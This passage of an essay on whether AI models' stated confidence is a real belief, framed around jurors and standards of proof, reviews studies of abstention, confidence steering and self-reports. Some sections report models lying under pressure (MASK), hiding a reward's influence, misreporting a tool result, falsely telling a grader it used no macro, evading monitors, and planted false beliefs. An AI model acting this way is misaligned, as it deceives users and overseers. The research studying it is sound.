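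A researcher with an accuracy probe may be in the position of the second juror. The probe finds a pattern that predicts errors, but the pattern counts as the model's own estimate only if the model relies on it. Miao and Ungar steered the direction behind stated confidence but only read the accuracy direction, so they didn't find out whether the accuracy direction influences the model's behavior. If it guided the model's choices, for example by making the model double-check an answer it had just called certain, the stated number would look much more like a performance. Until someone shows that, it is fairer to say that the model reports its confidence and that the confidence is badly founded.

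In that case, the stated confidence does come from an internal state, but that state tracks accuracy poorly. For example, the circuit that Zhao and colleagues found is internal and causes the stated number, and removing it lowers that number. A model that says "95 percent" because of this circuit is reporting a real fact about itself, which is how strongly it favors the answer it gave. Whether that state counts as a belief about the defendant depends on what else it does.

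## Does that state act as a belief or as readiness to commit?

A juror who is only 60 percent sure that the defendant was at the pharmacy shouldn't vote as if she were certain. If a model's internal confidence is anything like a belief, it should affect the model's decisions too. One of the easiest decisions to study is whether to answer a question.

### Giving models the option to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports an experiment in four phases. In the first, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models 1,000 trivia questions with four options each, such as who had received an engineering award in 2010. For every answer, they recorded the model's stated confidence, on the same ten-class scale as in the other DeepMind experiments, and its token-probability confidence,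 which they corrected by temperature scaling. No prompt had mentioned abstaining yet, so neither measure could be a side effect of deciding whether to abstain.

In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o had answered 63.7 percent of the questions correctly when it could not abstain. Given the option, it abstained on 56.6 percent and answered 69.1 percent of the rest correctly. Its token-probability confidence from the first phase helped to predict which questions it would skip. Each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The question's difficulty and the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia each had roughly a tenth of that influence. GPT-4o abstained half the time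 when its confidence was about 77 percent, and Gemma did so at about 38 percent.

Confidence was the best predictor, but it left a lot unexplained. GPT-4o's confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106. Pseudo-R² measures fit for yes-or-no outcomes, and 0 means that a predictor doesn't improve the fit at all.

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma's activations on 500 questions to test whether confidence causes abstention. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28 percent of the questions. With the strongest push towards low confidence it abstained on 66.5 percent, and with the strongest push towards high confidence it abstained on 7 percent. The researchers estimated that 67 percent of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26 percent from changes in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

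The swing in abstention is impressive, but that breakdown deserves less weight. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where the preference was slight, so the direction partly represents the preference for abstaining. The "confidence" in their breakdown also includes the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so using that confidence to explain its choice is close to circular.

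In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to answer only if it was more than a certain percentage sure, which is something like a standard of proof. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. For GPT-4o, this threshold and the model's confidence from the first phase had about equal influence on whether it abstained (standardised effects of 1.03 and 1.09). Predicting abstention from both, rather than from the threshold alone, raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

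The models applied the standard imprecisely, though. A model that is 80 percent confident and follows the instruction exactly should start abstaining when the threshold passes 80 percent. GPT-4o already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46 percent, Gemma at about 54, Qwen 80B at 67 and DeepSeek 671B at 76. Gemma had hardly abstained at all with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A court that told a model to convict only above 91 percent would have to check how the model behaved at that threshold.

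After GPT-4o had read its threshold, the token probabilities of the four answers predicted abstention almost perfectly, and the threshold itself added little to the prediction. The researchers take this as a sign that those probabilities already reflected the decision whether to abstain. Part of the effect is automatic, because the abstain option takes probability away from the others. Even so, a court would do better to ask a model how sure it is before explaining the standard of proof.

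Most of these results concern token-probability confidence, but a judge would see the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token-probability confidence. Yet it improved the prediction of abstention in every model, even after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence, difficulty and question content. In the second phase, it raised the pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064, with GPT-4o's rising from 0.153 to 0.215. It still helped in the fourth phase, though DeepSeek's gain was only 0.002. Stated confidence therefore seems to contain information about whether the model will abstain that has little to do with whether its answer is right.

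### Models that ignore the cost of a mistake

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker link between confidence and behavior. They told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose λ points, and abstaining would score 0. If c is the model's confidence, answering has an expected score of c − λ(1 − c), so the model should answer only when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 percent, the same threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio, and a penalty of 100 gives about 99 percent.

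As the penalty rose to 100, the models kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode stated 76 percent confidence on average. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence in only 12 percent of cases. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference to any of them.

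Wang and colleagues also applied the formula directly to the models' stated confidence, which improved every model's score on that exam. GPT-5-nano's average score, relative to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. This gain probably came from abstaining more often, rather than from the model being more confident in its correct answers. Its average confidence was about 51 percent, so the formula would have made it abstain on nearly every question, and abstaining on every question scores exactly 0.

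Differences in the prompts and models could help reconcile the two sets of results. The DeepMind prompts either urged caution or named a percentage, whereas Wang and colleagues expected the models to work out a percentage from a penalty. Most of their ten models were also small or fast versions. Smolin and Wilder tested both stronger and weaker models and found that the weaker ones used different thresholds when the same decision was framed differently. Even so, degrees of belief could explain how the weaker models' choices varied. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities or apply a decision rule to the number they state.

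Many jurors are probably like this. A juror may say she is 95 percent sure without having considered what percentage she would need to convict, and her certainty still affects her vote. A court could avoid the problem by asking the model only for a probability and applying the threshold itself. But the court would then be making the decision, so the decision would no longer be evidence that the model acts on its confidence.

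### Confidence that predicts the decision better than the truth

Kumaran followed up the odd finding about stated confidence in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a paper he wrote alone. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence without hearing anything about abstaining. Later, in a separate prompt, it sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to a user (who doesn't exist) or to abstain. Kumaran then compares how well the earlier rating predicts two things, whether the model stands by the answer and whether the answer is right:

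gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for being right

On the trivia questions, Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence was a fairly good predictor of whether the model would later stand by an answer or withhold it (AUROC 0.796). It was barely better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.533), a gap of about 0.26.

Kumaran tested four models without written reasoning on the trivia questions and a harder set of ten-option questions on science and mathematics. When the prompt for the later decision urged caution, the gaps for stated confidence on the ten-class scale ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 across the eight combinations of model and question set. For token-probability confidence, they ranged from −0.06 to +0.14, and six of the eight were no larger than +0.02. The pattern also held when the prompt didn't urge caution. GPT-4o then abstained on 35 percent of the trivia questions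 instead of 72 percent, but its gap for stated confidence rose from +0.12 to +0.18.

Models that reason at length before answering gave similar results. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and the reasoning mode of Qwen 3 235B on four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. On the science questions, GPT-oss-120B's stated confidence predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.77 and whether it abstained with an AUROC of 0.96.

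A positive gap is not very surprising, since the model itself determines whether it will stand by its answer but not whether the answer is right. A juror's certainty presumably predicts her own vote far better than it predicts whether the defendant did it, and we wouldn't conclude from this that she has no beliefs about the case. The comparison with token probabilities is more informative. They also predicted abstention, but mostly about as well as they predicted accuracy, so the gap is specific to the model's stated confidence.

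### Two explanations of the gap

Kumaran considers two explanations for the excess. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model abstains whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. If it withheld every answer rated below 60 percent, its ratings would predict abstention perfectly, no matter how poorly they predicted accuracy. In the second, stated confidence is the sum of an estimate of whether the answer is right and a readiness to commit that is unrelated to accuracy.

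To decide between them, he used token-probability confidence as a proxy for the model's evidence about the truth. He fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from token-probability confidence and kept the residual, the part the line didn't explain. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of the truth, he argues, the residual would be noise and predict neither accuracy nor abstention. If stated confidence also included a readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not accuracy.

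The results matched the second prediction. In the eight combinations of models without written reasoning, the leftover predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for being right was 0.49. The effect varied a lot in strength. On the trivia questions, the leftover kept about 90 percent of stated confidence's power to predict abstention in Gemma 4, but only 17 percent in GPT-4o. When Kumaran reversed the procedure and removed stated confidence from token-probability confidence, the remainder predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for abstaining and 0.69 for being right.

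For the reasoning models, he could do a similar analysis in seven combinations, removing the effects of both token-probability confidence and whether the answer was right. A median of 87 percent of the power to predict abstention remained. That figure is harder to interpret because token probabilities are a much weaker measure of a reasoning model's doubts.

The leftover should also predict abstention under the first explanation, a noisy estimate cut at a threshold, so the test has a problem. Suppose Gemma gives two answers with the same token-probability confidence, 70 percent, but for some reason unrelated to accuracy it rates one at 85 percent and the other at 55. If it withholds everything rated below 60, it will withhold the second. The leftovers, +15 and −15, then predict which answer it withholds but not which is right. They predict the withholding because the threshold applies to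 the noisy rating, so the noise helps to determine the decision.

Kumaran's prediction would hold if the noise affected only the rating, for instance if Gemma sometimes picked the wrong phrase on the scale. He asked for ratings and decisions in separate prompts, so such slips shouldn't carry over from one to the other. His result therefore counts against the leftover being only slips. In some combinations, answers with a lower leftover were right slightly more often, so the leftover is also unlikely to be evidence about the truth that the token probabilities missed.

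Neither finding rules out a lasting mistake in the model's estimate. Suppose a juror is too impressed by the shop assistant's confident manner. Her mistake raises the figure she gives when asked how sure she is, and leads her to vote guilty. If an analyst subtracted the real strength of the evidence from her stated certainty, the remainder would predict her vote but not the defendant's guilt. That remainder would come from her overly strong belief, not from a separate readiness to commit.

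### The later decision in the model's activations

Kumaran also looked for the decision to abstain inside Gemma 4, at the position right after its answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. This position corresponds to the one where Gemma 3 stores its confidence. A probe there predicted whether Gemma 4 would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached only 0.66. Before Gemma 4 had read the options or given an answer, the best AUROC for the later decision was 0.68, so most of the signal appeared after that. The results for Gemma 3 were almost the same, at 0.95 for abstaining and 0.64 for whether the answer was right.

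Kumaran plotted 2,000 of Gemma 4's answers along the direction that predicted the decision, and the answers fell into two fairly separate groups. The smaller group contained 15.7 percent of them, very close to the 15.3 percent on which Gemma 4 later abstained. If this split holds up, the state is less like a credence, which can take any value, and more like the German court's idea of a judge who either has or hasn't overcome her doubts. But a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can split its training examples into two distinct groups even when the underlying state is gradual. The AUROC of 0.94 is safer evidence than the two groups because it comes from answers that weren't used to train the probe.

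Kumaran then ran a steering experiment to test whether this kind of state affects the decision. He derived a direction for stated confidence much as in the Gemma 3 experiments, this time from 100 answers at each extreme, and did the same for token-probability confidence. The two directions overlapped, so he removed from the first whatever it shared with the second. Pushing the activations along the remaining part at the moment of decision changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. The effect was clear when he pushed towards low confidence and smaller when he pushed towards high confidence, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with.

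Steering along the part specific to token-probability confidence also changed abstention, so the decision draws on both stated and token-probability confidence. Kumaran didn't try to separate the two directions in Gemma 3, where they were too similar (a cosine of about 0.80) for the remaining parts to mean much. The evidence that something specific to stated confidence controls the decision therefore comes from one model and one set of questions. Kumaran also led the earlier abstention study, which used the same kind of trivia question, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

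### Standing behind an answer and believing it

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is best understood as a "behaviour-facing readout" of the model's readiness to commit to its answer. He doesn't deny that it is a form of confidence, and it separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But his conclusion could be interpreted to mean that the state behind stated confidence resembles acceptance more than belief. That interpretation would matter to courts, though he isn't writing about them.

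To accept a claim is to be prepared to act on it, whether or not one believes it. A state that predicts whether a model will give a user its answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right seems to fit that description. If such a model outputs 95 percent confidence that the defendant was at the pharmacy, this would be like a juror announcing that she is ready to vote guilty. Cohen wanted juries to say what they accept, so he would have no objection in principle. Article 353 and the Anastasia judgment require the decider to be convinced, so her readiness would not be enough under either.

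On a dispositional account like Schwitzgebel's, however, readiness to stand behind a claim is part of believing it. Someone who says the defendant was there, repeats it when challenged and keeps quiet about things she doubts is behaving as a believer does. She may believe it on poor grounds, as people often do.

Gemma 4's state also differs from acceptance in one respect. Cohen's acceptance is a policy that a person decides to adopt, usually for some purpose, whereas Gemma 4's state was there before the model had any decision to make about using the answer. People also normally become more careful about what they accept when mistakes have worse consequences, without becoming less sure of what happened. Wang and colleagues found that models' stated confidence stayed nearly flat as the penalty for an error rose, which is how a belief should behave. This is only weak support, since the same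 models barely changed their decisions either and may have ignored the penalty.

For now, the dispositional reading seems slightly better, because nothing in these experiments gave a model a reason to go ahead on a claim it doubted or to set aside one it believed. Researchers could supply such a reason by adding a confession to the pharmacy file, asking a model how sure it is that the defendant was there, and then telling it that the judge has excluded the confession. The model would have to give a verdict on the remaining evidence and say again how sure it is, all things considered. If its verdict changed to an acquittal while its confidence and the state behind it stayed high, the state would look like a belief. If the state changed with the verdict, it would be better described as acceptance.

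They could also check for the other dispositions in Schwitzgebel's cluster, such as concluding that the defendant's sister is lying or mistaken, because a model might stand by its answer without having any of them.

Answering trivia questions is, in any case, very different from reaching a verdict. A model can abstain on a question about an engineering award and leave the matter open without consequence, but a criminal court that isn't convinced has to acquit, which may free a guilty man. The court also decides by weighing evidence on both sides instead of recalling a fact. A closer test would use staged cases in which the researchers know what happened. They could ask the model for a verdict under different standards of proof and measure the same gap, with verdicts in place of abstentions.

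The result would matter to a court whether it called the state a belief or a readiness to commit. A judge who asks a model how sure it is wants to know how likely the finding is to be wrong. If an answer of "95 percent" mostly predicts whether the model will stick to its finding, she learns little from it beyond the finding itself.

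## Can confidence be produced without the state behind it?

When Gemma rated its trivia answers in the DeepMind experiments, an internal state helped to produce the ratings. But nobody had told Gemma how sure to sound or given it a reason to mislead. A court's model would have been trained by a developer, would work under instructions, and might face a lawyer who wanted a different answer. Any of these could change the model's stated confidence without changing the state behind it.

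### Training a model to sound sure

To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers ask people to rate its answers and train it to produce the kind that raters prefer. If raters favor answers that sound confident, the training rewards confidence whether or not the model has grounds for it. That may be part of why Xiong and colleagues found chatbots mostly overconfident, though the models could also have learned this from ordinary human writing. To isolate the effect of the ratings, researchers would need to compare a model before and after this training. If its stated confidence rose while the internal signal stayed the same, the ratings would have taught it only to sound more confident.

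Cacioli directly trained the confidence stated by Gemma 3 4B, the small model that had claimed near-maximum confidence in almost every trivia answer. The model answered 2,000 new questions ten times each. Cacioli then set a target confidence for each question, from 5 percent if all ten answers were wrong to 95 percent if all ten were right, and trained the model to state it.

Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had a target confidence of 95 percent, so the model had almost no examples of when to express doubt. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which is close to chance, and its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. The plan required Cacioli to stop after this result.

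Cacioli then tried again with the other 893 questions included, and the AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the original model's token probabilities had achieved. The new model almost always stated either 5 or 95 percent. It was right 22.3 percent of the time when it said 5 and 77.1 percent when it said 95, so a court would still have to correct both figures. On exam-style questions, the AUROC rose less, from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli calls the second attempt exploratory because it came after the first had failed. It also used only one model and one training run.

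As a control, Cacioli trained another copy on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled at random. It learned the shuffled numbers about as well as the first copy had learned the real ones, but on new questions its AUROC was 0.501, about chance. The control shows how easily training can teach a model to state confidence that has nothing to do with its chances of being right.

The rescued model is harder to classify. Before training, a probe on the model's activations could already separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.837. Training may have taught the model to report that information, or to recognize the kinds of questions it always gets wrong. Patching experiments like those on the larger Gemma could help distinguish these explanations.

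### Confident instructions and borrowed characters

Instructions can raise a model's stated confidence without any training. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about attitude in the prompt consistently made models state higher confidence and weakened the link between that confidence and their token probabilities. Asking the models to match their stated confidence to those probabilities had no significant effect.

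The added confidence looks like a performance, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. Gemma's ratings depended mostly on an internal evaluation that its token probabilities didn't capture. A confident tone in the prompt might have changed a similar evaluation as well as the model's wording. To find out, researchers would have to read and alter the internal confidence signal while giving the instruction.

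*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines how models internally represent truth, though not how confident they are. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny any knowledge of DNA. The researchers measured whether its internal representation of such facts changed to match the role. Prompts, examples and even fine-tuning on a historical persona changed what the models said without substantially changing that representation. "Character training", a deeper form of persona training, did begin to shift it, most clearly in larger models.

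If this carries over to evidence in a case file, a model told to argue as the prosecutor would usually keep its own view of whether the defendant was at the pharmacy. But the helpful assistant that answers the court is also a character that developers have trained, so dropping the prosecutor role wouldn't settle whose belief the court wants.

### Pressure and rewards

A model might state its real view when asked neutrally but abandon it when given a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure this separately from accuracy. A model is dishonest if it says the opposite of what it believes, even when the statement is true, while a sincere false statement is only inaccurate.

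The benchmark has about 1,500 examples. Each contains a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, and a prompt that gives the model an incentive to misstate it. Researchers also ask the model about the claim three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program checks whether the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief. A response doesn't count as a lie if the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief.

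Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 percent (Grok 2) of examples. Current models may do much better or worse. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Their greater accuracy evidently didn't make them more likely to state the facts under pressure.

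*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of situation, which include inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods and doubling down on an earlier false statement. A model that continues a misleading press release is partly playing a role, like a barrister who argues for a client she thinks is guilty. But Ren and colleagues chose situations in which the text could plausibly deceive somebody, and excluded obvious fiction.

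The paper defines belief by how the model behaves when it isn't under pressure, so it can't rule out that the neutral answer is a performance too. Its automatic scoring agreed with the researchers' own labels 86.4 percent of the time. The scoring also counts only false statements, so a model could pass while leaving out that the shop assistant had first picked another man.

MASK records whether a model changes its claim, but not whether its confidence falls when a lawyer says "You can't be serious". Researchers could adapt the method by asking for the model's confidence after such a remark, then asking again in neutral terms once the lawyer has gone. If the figure fell and then recovered, the drop was probably sycophantic.

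Rewards can also change an answer without the model mentioning them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one until they added a line of code to its instructions that rewarded even numbers. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they altered its activations at a single token to represent a penalty instead of a reward, it gave odd numbers much more often.

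Picking a number doesn't express a belief, and the behavior depended heavily on the exact prompt. Still, the experiment shows why a court can't rely on a model to disclose what influenced it. If the instructions for a court's model rewarded convictions, the model might cite only the phone record and the identification in its written reasons.

### False facts trained into a model

A model can also sincerely believe something because somebody planted the belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and tested how deeply the model believed them. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350.

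The researchers compared three methods: stating the claim in a carefully written prompt, editing specific parts of the model's network, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. For each method, they tested whether the model applied the claim to related tasks, held on to it when challenged, and represented it internally the same way it represented true statements.

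Editing the network did poorly, while the prompt did well at first. When asked to write code for a smart oven, for instance, the prompted model used the false temperature. But its support for the false claims dropped sharply when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and say what it actually believed, and it often gave them up in a debate with another language model. Beliefs implanted with documents mostly survived both challenges, and a model given beliefs this way sometimes tried to persuade its opponent in the debate.

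Reflection didn't help much either. The team implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Making it think longer before answering had almost no effect on its support for them. In one case, the model considered the usual advice to bake at 350 degrees and still chose 450. Article 353 relies on jurors questioning themselves, but a model can question itself at length and still keep a false belief that someone implanted.

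Claims that contradict basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. That looks like one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

In the internal tests, a standard truth probe labeled most of the implanted claims true and the real facts false, whether the model had been trained on documents or only prompted. The probe therefore suggested that the prompted model believed the claims, although the challenges had suggested it did not. The probe result also seems to conflict with the finding that role-play leaves a model's representation of truth largely unchanged. One possible reason is that Slocum and colleagues' prompts tried to convince the model that the claims were true, whereas a model can play Darwin without anyone arguing that he was right.

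A second set of probes, trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods, detected most of them in a smaller Llama model. Among the claims implanted by training on invented documents, the probes missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The probes may sometimes have picked up quirks of the documents, so the model may have believed some of the claims they detected.

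The claims that escaped detection resemble the facts of an ordinary crime. A claim that a particular man was at a pharmacy is plausible, and nothing in a model's earlier training is likely to contradict it. If someone trained a court's model on fabricated documents that put him there, it might believe them and report its belief sincerely. It would then pass a test of sincerity. But like the juror who made up her mind from a newspaper, it would break a rule such as article 427, because its belief came from material that the parties never argued over in court.

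Case files normally reach a model through the prompt, and developers may find ways to make a model believe what it reads there. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents about many false facts, so that it would treat any new fact in a marked part of the prompt as something it had learned. The method worked almost as well as training on each fact separately on some tests and fell short on others, but the rate of belief kept rising as the researchers added more facts. A court should be wary of that ability, because much of a case file is disputed and a good judge doesn't take a statement as true just because it is in the file.

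### What a model can report about itself

Someone who questions herself "in silence and meditation" needs a way to find out what she thinks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models can detect changes in their own activations. He recorded the activation pattern that a word such as "dust" produces, then added it to a model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

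At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials. To count as a success, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also made injections while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often, so it's unlikely that the injections just biased it toward answering yes to any question.

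The model's failures matter to a court as much as its successes. At its best, the model failed in four out of five trials. When it succeeded, it often added colorful descriptions of how the thought felt. Lindsey couldn't verify these descriptions and thinks the model may have made them up.

In a second experiment, he put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally disowned the word, but accepted it as its own if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activations when deciding what it meant. It also means that someone able to alter those activations could get the model to stand by a statement it hadn't chosen to make.

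In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models and found that models may detect a change without identifying it. At the best layer, 53.9 percent of Qwen3-235B's coherent answers reported an injection, but at most 13.9 percent named the right concept at any layer. About three quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". At one of the settings where the test worked well, 29 percent of its answers also claimed that it felt as though it had hands.

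*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. The researchers removed the injection before asking the model to pick the concept by number from a freshly shuffled list. The answers still contained information about which concept had been injected, and a lingering tendency to say the word wouldn't have produced the right number.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting injections shows self-monitoring. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when given a separate answer for tampering with the text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. The models may have been detecting only that something was odd.

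Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as states, but a model could be sincere without this. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large. The rule's report would come from the state it describes, even though the rule does no further self-examination. A model's stated confidence could be sincere in the same way. It is less clear whether this would satisfy article 353, which requires jurors to examine themselves as well as answer honestly.

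Self-examination is also useful to a court only if the model learns something an outsider couldn't. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen predicted Llama's accuracy better than Llama did. When neither saw the answers, they did about equally well at predicting each model's accuracy. Moran and Whiting's comparison of 20 models had broadly similar results.

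*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the wider evidence on such privileged access is mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations did better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. Perhaps a model has better access to what it will do than to whether it is right. That would fit Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is true.

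### Checking sincerity from outside

If self-reports are unreliable, a court could ask an expert to read the model's activations instead. One approach is to train a probe to detect deception, which requires examples of sincere and insincere statements. Researchers can label those examples only if they already have some way to tell what the model believes. MASK's comparison of a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure could provide the labels, but the probe would learn any mistakes in them.

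Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the way a task is marked. The company found an internal signal that accompanies this behavior and built probes to detect it in real time. But cheating on a task differs from lying about a belief, and probes for one kind of falsehood don't always detect another; the truth probes, for example, missed sycophancy.

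Another approach translates activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both receive a greater reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The rebuilt activations captured roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

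In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it, but declined. It never mentioned in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test, yet the translation of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked the translations indirectly. They made test situations more realistic, among other changes, and signs of suspicion became less common in the translations, as they had predicted.

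The method can also expose a misleading account of how a model reached its answer. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been told to report the tool's results accurately. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer, which a separate analysis of its computations supported. A model could similarly decide the pharmacy case from the first few pages of the file and then present its finding as the result of weighing everything.

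But the translations often contain false details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might include a source that isn't in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers established this by checking claims about the text the model was reading, but they can't yet tell how often claims about the model's own thinking are wrong. If a single translation described the model as doubting the shop assistant, an expert should treat it as a lead to test by other means.

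Even so, Lindsey (2026) thinks it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. His reason, given in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less to check in the text.

### Learning to pass the test

Any of these tests becomes weaker evidence once developers train models to pass it. If a developer rewards a model whenever its stated confidence matches a probe's reading, the model may learn to report the state that the probe measures. But training can also change the activations, so that the probe reads 95 percent whenever the model is about to say "95 percent". The scores would look equally good in both cases.

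Models can adapt to a test even if nobody uses it as a reward. The research roundup *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that training data describing monitors or the design of evaluations led models to evade monitors and score as safer. A model may also make a declaration to influence its grader. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program declaring that it had used none. The model's translated activations suggested that the line was meant to mislead a grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no sign of this in its written output.

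A court could require an independent examiner to withhold some tests from the developer and run them on each new version. Ideally, the tests would change the model's internal estimate as well as measure it. If lowering that estimate no longer lowered the stated confidence, a close match between the two on a probe would be weak evidence that the confidence depended on the estimate. However, *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

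In a criminal trial, the defence can't properly challenge a sincerity test without knowing how it works, but a published test may end up in the text that future models learn from. A judge could let the defence's expert inspect the test under a confidentiality order. If the details leaked, the examiner would need a new test before the court could trust the next version of the model.

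## How human judges and jurors do on the same tests

If a juror writes "yes" on the ballot, the law treats her as convinced without testing her. But psychologists have spent decades asking people to judge invented cases, and the results give a fair idea of how a human juror would do on the tests of tracking, source, conduct and stability.

### How jurors become convinced

Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, asked people from American jury pools to reach verdicts on their own. They proposed that a juror first turns the evidence into a story and then looks for the verdict that best fits the story. Witnesses describe events out of order, and often nobody saw the crucial moment, so jurors fill the gaps with what they know about similar events and how people behave. They then decide based on the story rather than the original evidence.

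Hastie and Pennington later applied this "story model" to O.J. Simpson's murder trial in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996). They argue that a juror's confidence in a story depends partly on its coverage, meaning how much of the evidence it explains, and on its coherence. A coherent story doesn't contradict itself, matches what the juror thinks usually happens, and isn't missing an important part such as a motive. A juror is less sure of a story if a rival one is coherent too. The prosecution told a single story, in which a jealous ex-husband drove to his former wife's home, killed her and another man, and hurried back to catch a flight. The defence suggested, among other things, that a detective had planted blood and that technicians had contaminated samples. A juror who found one of those stories coherent would have been less sure of the prosecution's, however much evidence it explained.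 Hastie and Pennington admit that their account of the verdict is speculative, because they knew little about the jurors.

Coverage and coherence are sensible signs of truth, though a skilled liar can supply both. The lack of a rival story is a weaker sign, because a juror may not have looked for one. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes some jurors who pick out the evidence for one story and ignore what doesn't fit, and others who build several stories and compare them. The jurors with only one story tended to be very certain.

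### Evidence that shifts to fit the verdict

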